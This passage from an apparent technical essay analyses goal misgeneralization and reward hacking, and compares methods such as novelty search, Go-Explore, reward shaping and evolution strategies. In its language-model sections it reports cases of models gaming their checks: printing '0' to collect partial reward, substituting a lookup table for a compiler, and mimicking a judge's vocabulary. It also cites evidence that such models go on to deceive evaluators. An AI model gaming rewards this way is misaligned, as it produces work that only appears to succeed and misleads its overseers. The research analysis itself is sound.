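An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often agents would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this, even when it had always been at the end of the level in training. The coin therefore influenced where they went but did not determine it.

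Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped more. An agent that always ran to the end would lose at most 2% of the reward during this training, so even a small difference in reward can have a large effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, the agents kept relying on location until the cheese appeared over quite a large region in training.

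Even the hypothesis that the agent learned to "reach the end" is too simple, because the two networks used in training learned different proxies from the same reward. The actor chose the moves, and the critic predicted future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

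In another experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. In a different game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was an easier goal to learn because agents find keys more often than they earn rewards.

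### Making rare levels count

If training is imprecise, including a few levels that separate the proxy from the goal may not prevent a policy from learning the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose training stops within 0.02 of the best average reward, and the proxy fails on 1% of levels. Pursuing the proxy everywhere then lowers the average reward by at most 0.01, so training may produce a policy that does this, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

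Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent earns there. Minimax regret training pairs the agent with a second algorithm that selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent follows the proxy, this algorithm can fill the training with levels where the proxy fails, which can raise the average loss from 0.01 to as much as 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent's worst-case regret is within some margin of the lowest possible, its reward is within the same margin of the best possible on every mix of the available levels.

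They compared this approach with ordinary training in three types of maze, varying the share of levels that separated the proxy from the goal from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to succeed in two of the maze types and 1% in the third. In the maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The strongest method, which edited levels and used the best possible score for each, succeeded in all three maze types at every share tested above zero.

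Designers rarely know the best possible score on a level, so most practical methods estimate it from the agent's own best result there. This worked badly in the maze with keys and chests. The agent seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate of its regret there was too low, and the algorithm didn't select those levels often enough. One of the regret-based methods then did worse than ordinary training.

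If no training levels separate the proxy from the goal, the reward favors neither, and regret-based training helps only if it can create levels that do separate them. If any such levels exist, the reward favors the goal, but the signal is weak when they are rare, as in supervised learning when only a few examples contradict an easy feature. Regret-based training also assumes that the reward is correct on these rare levels. If the designer never checked it there, training would concentrate on the levels where the reward is least reliable.

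### Language models

When a language model exploits its tests, any of the three causes could be responsible. To identify the cause, a study has to report the reward for the exploit, the highest reward an honest solution can earn, and how often honest attempts succeed. Suppose an exploit passes 90% of the time and a model's honest attempts pass 40% of the time. Fully reliable honest solutions would earn more than the exploit, so the problem is getting the model to produce them reliably. If the exploit always passes, even a perfect honest model can only match it, so the problem is the reward. A graph showing exploits increasing during training could look the same in both cases.

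Published figures decide some cases better than others:

| Case | Reward for the proxy | Reward for the intended behavior | What the figures support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing "0" instead of solving Lua problems | 0.2 | 1 for a correct program | Proxy was easier to reach |
| Lookup table in place of a C compiler | 97% of visible tests | 53% for a partial compiler, 100% for a finished one | Proxy was easier to reach, and a fuller table would tie |
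| Text optimized for a small reward model | High, despite low quality | Unknown for the best possible answers | Reward overrated poor text |
| Fetching existing software repairs | 72.3% success | 60.0% for all attempts | Undecided |
| Copying a judge's vocabulary | 80.0% pass rate | Unknown for good explanations in other words | Undecided |

In the third row, training Laidlaw and colleagues' language model on the small reward model alone lowered its score under the larger one from 16.37 to 9.16. The small reward model must therefore have scored some poor answers too high, but the drop doesn't show that it scored them above the best honest ones.

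The last row comes from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). An automatic procedure revised the instructions for a language model that identified defects, and a second model judged the first model's explanations. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. The judge clearly rewarded wording. We would need its pass rate for correct explanations in different words to tell whether it also undervalued better explanations.

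A reward that checks only the final answer to a reasoning problem gives a correct guess the same score as a correct derivation. If the model guesses using a shortcut that fails on other problems, adding those problems to the training data can separate the two. If the answers are always right but the model makes up the reasoning, the reward has to assess the reasoning as well.

Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking cites evidence that models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive evaluators and conceal their intentions. This evidence makes early exploits more worrying, but it doesn't explain what led the model to the first exploit.

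### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The survey also proposes a general explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from an answer has many aspects, such as truth, safety and tone, but a reward reduces them to a single score. Different behaviors can then receive the same score. The hypothesis attributes reward hacking to three interacting forces:

1. Compression loses information about what people want.
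2. Optimization pushes the model toward behavior that scores well because of this loss.
3. The model and its evaluator adapt to each other, which can preserve shared blind spots instead of removing them.

Wang and colleagues use these forces to explain exploits at four levels. A model may exaggerate surface features such as length, take shortcuts in its reasoning, exploit its judge's biases, or tamper with the tests.

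Compressing quality into a single number doesn't by itself imply hacking, however. Wahi points out that one number can rank every answer correctly for a particular task. If a reward equals the true value plus a constant, every score is wrong, but optimizing the reward is safe. When the proxy and the goal earn equal scores, the scores also can't explain why a model chooses the proxy. Wang and colleagues argue that the proxy often takes less effort to produce. The model's starting probabilities can also decide between behaviors with equal rewards. Explaining why padded answers often score higher than concise ones requires a further assumption, that the reward overvalues length.

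More optimization doesn't always lower the true reward. It didn't fall in most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, and Wahi cites an analysis in which it can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. How far a model moves from its starting behavior is also a poor measure of the danger. If a system draws 16 answers and returns the one with the highest score, the KL divergence from its original behavior is at most 1.84. But if an exploit has the highest score, the system returns it 81% of the time when it appears in 10% of the original answers, and 15% of the time when it appears in 1%.

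The hypothesis fits misspecified rewards best. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the names for reward hacking and closely related problems, but the reward in CoinRun lost no information about the goal. The agent received it only for reaching the coin, so a more detailed reward would not have helped, while moving the coin in a few training levels greatly improved the result. The hypothesis doesn't explain the Lua models either, because their reward clearly favored correct programs.

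## Methods for getting past deceptive objectives

If a reward favors the intended behavior but training ends at a proxy, a different search method may still find the intended behavior. If it does so with the same reward and training situations, the original failure was one of search. If the new method also fails, the cause is still unknown, because another might succeed. Linkage learning and Baldwinian local search have succeeded under these conditions on trap functions. Researchers have tried other methods on robots, video games and language models.

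### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze within a time limit. The usual fitness score was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. The maze had dead ends near the goal, so a robot that stopped in one scored higher than a robot partway along the real route. The reward was sound, because reaching the goal still earned the highest score.

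Novelty search replaces fitness with a measure of how unusual each robot's behavior is:

1. Run each network in the maze and record where its robot stops.
2. Average the squared distances from that point to the 15 nearest stopping points of other robots, both current ones and those in an archive.
3. Add the robot to the archive if its average is above a threshold.
4. Breed from the networks with the highest averages.
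5. End the search when a robot stops within five units of the goal.

The goal's location matters only in the last step. Once several robots have stopped in a dead end, stopping there again receives a low score, so networks that steer robots elsewhere produce more offspring.

Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, with novelty, with fitness and with random scores. NEAT starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. These are the numbers of runs that solved each maze:

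| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while fitness-based search needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, the same algorithm could produce networks that reach the goal, so fitness-based search failed because it didn't find them.

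It is less clear whether fitness misled the search. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time, so a flat objective, which gives no guidance, would also count. Selecting for fitness solved the hard maze about as often as selecting on random scores, so the success rates alone don't show that fitness was worse than no guidance. The better evidence that it misled the search is that robots evolved for fitness clustered in the dead ends.

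Novelty search also did better than fitness-based search on a two-legged walking task, where early robots score best by falling as far forward as they can. In 15 seconds, its robots walked 4.0 meters on average and 13.7 meters at best, compared with 2.9 and 6.8 meters for fitness-based search.

### Large behavior spaces and quality diversity

One objection is that most novel behavior is useless. For example, in the maze with missing walls, a robot could always stop somewhere new in the empty space outside without learning anything about getting around walls.

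Novelty search seems able to handle many measurements of behavior. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per run, or 400 numbers in all, novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before. They think walls and physics help by limiting what a robot can do, and that NEAT helps by trying simple networks first. They expect novelty search to struggle on tasks such as pattern classification, which lack such limits.

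Results also depend on which behaviors count as the same. In one experiment, robots counted as identical if they stopped at the same distance from the goal, in any direction. A robot on the correct route could therefore count as nothing new if another had stopped in a dead end at the same distance, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

Quality-diversity algorithms address the objection by using the score as well. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, divides the possible behaviors into cells and keeps the highest-scoring candidate found in each. Candidates compete only within their own cell, so a robot in a dead end can't displace a lower-scoring robot in another cell.

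This can greatly speed up search on a trap function. In an example with ten four-bit traps, the behavior is the number of 1s, and the search starts with the string of all 0s. At each step, it picks a filled cell at random and flips one random bit of that cell's string. The cells fill in order, and the search reaches the string of all 1s after about 5,400 steps on average. The (1+1) EA takes about 19 million tries to escape ten trapped blocks.

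This works because increasing the number of 1s happens to lead to the best string. Suppose the cells for a single four-bit trap instead group strings by how often they switch between 0 and 1. The strings 0001 and 0111 both switch once, so they share a cell, which keeps 0001 because it scores higher. Once each cell holds its best string other than 1111, no stored string has more than two 1s, and any string with three 1s scores too low to replace one. No single flip of a stored string then produces 1111, so the search is trapped again. Quality diversity answers the objection only if the designer can choose cells that keep the useful intermediate steps.

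### Go-Explore

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call some rewards in reinforcement learning "deceptive". Their example is a robot that has to find a coffee machine. If the robot is rewarded only for arriving, the reward is sparse, and the robot may never earn it by chance. A reward for getting closer is deceptive if it leads the robot into a dead end. Detailed rewards also risk reward hacking, they write, for example if the robot drives through a wall to reach the machine.

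They blame poor exploration on two problems. An algorithm can forget how to reach a promising place, or its random exploratory actions can stop it from getting back there. Go-Explore addresses both:

1. Keep an archive of situations, with similar ones grouped into a cell, and the best known sequence of actions for reaching each cell.
2. Choose a cell and return to it without exploring on the way.
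3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new cells, and update a known cell if the new route to it is shorter or scores higher.

In most of the experiments, Go-Explore returned to a cell by restoring a saved simulator state. A second stage trained a policy to imitate the best sequences under less predictable conditions.

The video game Pitfall has sparse and deceptive rewards. According to *Go-Explore* (2019), 32 positive rewards are scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so an agent that stays put outscores one that explores a little and finds nothing. Earlier algorithms scored zero under the same test conditions, while Go-Explore averaged 6,954 points, slightly above the human average of 6,463. When its cells recorded the room and the agent's position, the average rose to 102,571 out of a possible 112,000.

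The game's scoring was the same throughout, so the earlier algorithms had failed at search. Go-Explore had the unusual advantage of being able to restore saved states, but this doesn't fully explain its results. A version that had to play its way back to each cell still averaged 20,093 points on Pitfall, using cells defined by room and position.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the correct shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, while policies trained from Go-Explore's discoveries succeeded in 99% of trials. This result shows how Go-Explore handles a flat objective rather than a deceptive one, since no reward led the arm the wrong way.

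### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds extra reward for signs of progress. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm tried this on a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for a move from s to s′:

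γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates it with a bicycle that has four positions on the way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, each move loses one point, and γ is 1.

| Shaping | Move toward goal | Move back | Both moves |
|---|---|---|---|
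| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 points for each move toward the goal | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Potential that rises by 3 per position | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, riding back and forth gains a point each time, and enough repetitions add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. With a potential, moving back subtracts the bonus gained by moving forward. Over a whole run, the added rewards sum to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If all runs start and end in the same states, shaping adds the same amount to each.

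Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based reward shaping never changes which policies are best, and that any other kind of added reward can change them on some task. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping without this guarantee.

A potential can remove a valley from the rewards for individual steps. In the earlier coding example, a lookup table scores 6, a partial parser 2, a parser with operator precedence 3, and a finished evaluator 10. If each edit earns the change in score, the three edits earn −4, +1 and +7. Suppose the partial parser has a potential of 5, the parser with precedence 6, and the other two programs 0. When each edit also earns the change in potential, the rewards become +1, +2 and +1, still 4 in total. An agent that stops at the partial parser loses its 5 points of potential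 and ends at −4, as before.

Potential-based shaping helps a learner that scores each edit separately, but not one that scores only the total. Klassen points out that shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the potential of the starting state. The exact policy gradient and its basins of attraction therefore stay the same. When GRPO scores whole answers, shaping has no effect, because all answers in a group start from the same prompt and subtracting the group's average cancels the shared shift.

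Wiewiora proved a related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For algorithms that estimate the future reward of each action, shaping leads to the same updates as starting with estimates based on the potential. Shaping therefore gives the search a better starting point without changing its goal.

The ideal potential is the highest future reward obtainable from each state. Every mistake then brings an immediate penalty, and the best actions bring none on average. But knowing those values would mean having already solved the task, so in practice designers use an estimate, such as the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed.

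### Curricula and process rewards

A curriculum trains on easier tasks before the real one, and a process reward scores the steps of a solution as well as its result. Both can help in the same way as the smaller terms in a staircase function, which let a network find a large term a few bits at a time. An easy task that shares nothing with the hard one doesn't help, just as a smaller term made of unrelated bits doesn't. Lehman and Stanley call curricula difficult and ad hoc, because the designer has to know the intermediate steps in advance.

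A successful curriculum is also weaker evidence about the cause of a failure than a successful change of optimizer, because its early tasks may include situations that separate the proxy from the goal, such as levels where the coin is not at the end. The curriculum could then succeed by repairing the training data, as minimax-regret training does.

Process rewards are most useful when complete successes are rare. Suppose a proof has four steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. A reward for the finished proof reinforces one attempt in 10,000, while a reward for each correct step reinforces the first step in one attempt in ten.

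Rewards for partial progress can also create a new proxy, as the bicycle's bonus did. If each valid step earns 0.1 and a finished proof earns 1, a four-step proof earns 1.4, but 20 true but pointless statements earn 2. The designer can avoid this by using a potential, which here is an estimate of the chance that a partial proof will succeed. The designer rewards each step by the change in the potential and sets the potential to zero at the end. Pointless steps then earn nothing, and mistakes in the estimates cancel over the whole attempt. The 0.2 points for Lua programs that ran but printed the wrong output lacked this safeguard, because the model kept the points.

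### Evolution strategies for language models

The cleanest test of a search failure is to keep the reward and change only the optimizer. Evolution strategies (ES) make this possible for language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the following procedure to train models with up to 14 billion parameters:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add small random numbers to all the weights of each.
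2. Let each copy answer the training questions, always choosing its most likely next token, and calculate its reward.
3. Subtract the average reward of the copies and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Move the original weights by the average of the random changes, each weighted by its copy's adjusted reward.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains that this method maximizes the average reward over randomly perturbed models. With tiny perturbations, this is nearly the same as following the ordinary gradient. Larger perturbations smooth the objective, which could remove narrow local optima where the optimizer would otherwise get stuck.

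The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. ES beat both PPO and GRPO on all seven models. The smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved 0.1% of the puzzles before training, 0.5% after GRPO and 14.4% after ES. This suggests that GRPO failed on that model because of its search, which probably found almost no correct answers to reinforce.

Later results make the general advantage doubtful. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same ES code against a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO did better in seven of eight combinations of model and task. Two models appear in both Countdown comparisons:

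| Model and method | Accuracy in Qiu, Gan and colleagues | Accuracy in Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ES | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 14.5% | 37.6% |

The GRPO results changed far more than the ES results. Differences in evaluation may explain part of this, but GRPO's low scores in the first comparison are poor evidence that the objective had trapped it. Abdi and colleagues didn't test the 0.5B model.

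*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found a small advantage for ES on four tasks with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. On Countdown, ES reached 78.6% and GRPO 74.5%. Accuracy never dropped sharply in models whose weights lay on a straight line between the two solutions, so on these tasks ES didn't cross a region of low accuracy that had held GRPO back.

ES moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO, mostly at random. Hoy and colleagues derived the distance expected from random movement alone as α√(dT/N), where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of updates and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, four billion parameters, 100 updates and 30 copies, the formula gives about 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.3.

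This movement has side effects. After a model was trained on the four tasks in turn, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose slightly with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues also found that a model trained with ES kept losing earlier abilities after it had stopped improving on the new task.

### Do evolution strategies reduce reward hacking?

Qiu, Gan and colleagues also report that ES is less prone to reward hacking. Their experiment rewarded a model for concise answers but not directly for correct ones. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was zero or very small, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. ES had no penalty and, according to the paper, never hacked the reward, although it earned about as much reward as GRPO. However, *Replacing RL w Parameter Based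 Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the paper, mentions a couple of hacked ES examples.

The experiment had only four runs per setting. The published averages also leave out the hacked GRPO runs, so they don't show how much reward the nonsense earned. The optimizer wasn't the only difference either, because the ES copies always chose the most likely token, while GRPO sampled tokens at random. Qiu, Gan and colleagues suggest that random sampling makes a nonsense symbol more likely to turn up.

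This reward was misspecified because it didn't distinguish a short correct answer from short nonsense. ES may have avoided exploiting that flaw, but doing so is different from escaping a deceptive objective.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues offer a second explanation, that a hacked solution is usually fragile. If small changes to the model's parameters break it, its average reward over perturbed copies will be low. They say their broader account of why the two methods behave differently still lacks direct evidence. Commenters on the forum post doubted that exploits are generally more fragile than honest solutions. One also described a case in which one copy in 1,000 finds an exploit worth 100 points while the others earn 1. After step 3, that copy has a weight of about 32 and each of the others about −0.03, so the model moves strongly toward the exploit. A population of 30 would include such a copy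 only about 3% of the time, but training draws a new population hundreds of times.

Later comparisons by Abdi, Hoy and their colleagues measured accuracy and forgetting, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim about hacking. Another commenter suggested testing the proposed explanation directly by measuring how quickly the reward falls around hacked and honest solutions.

### Better search with a bad reward

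Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimization process produces both discoveries and exploits. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, and it helped win the game. The move was a discovery because winning was what the designers wanted. If a reward omits something the designer cares about, an equally inventive search can exploit the omission.

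Misspecification affects the methods in this section differently:

| Method | Effect when the reward is misspecified |
|---|---|
| Novelty search | No pressure toward the exploit, until someone uses the reward to pick the final solution |
| MAP-Elites | Keeps the exploit in its cell, and may collect a different one in every cell |
| Go-Explore | Saves the exploit, then trains a policy to repeat it reliably |
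| Potential-based shaping | Leaves the exploit as the best policy and may speed up learning it |
| Process rewards | Can help if they check what the final reward misses, but can add exploits of their own |
| Evolution strategies | May miss a fragile exploit, but no protection against a robust one |

MAP-Elites has an advantage here because its archive contains many different solutions that a person can inspect. Someone who recognizes the exploits can discard them and choose a lower-scoring solution that achieves the intended goal. Go-Explore's archive could serve the same purpose if a person checked its action sequences before the second stage of training.
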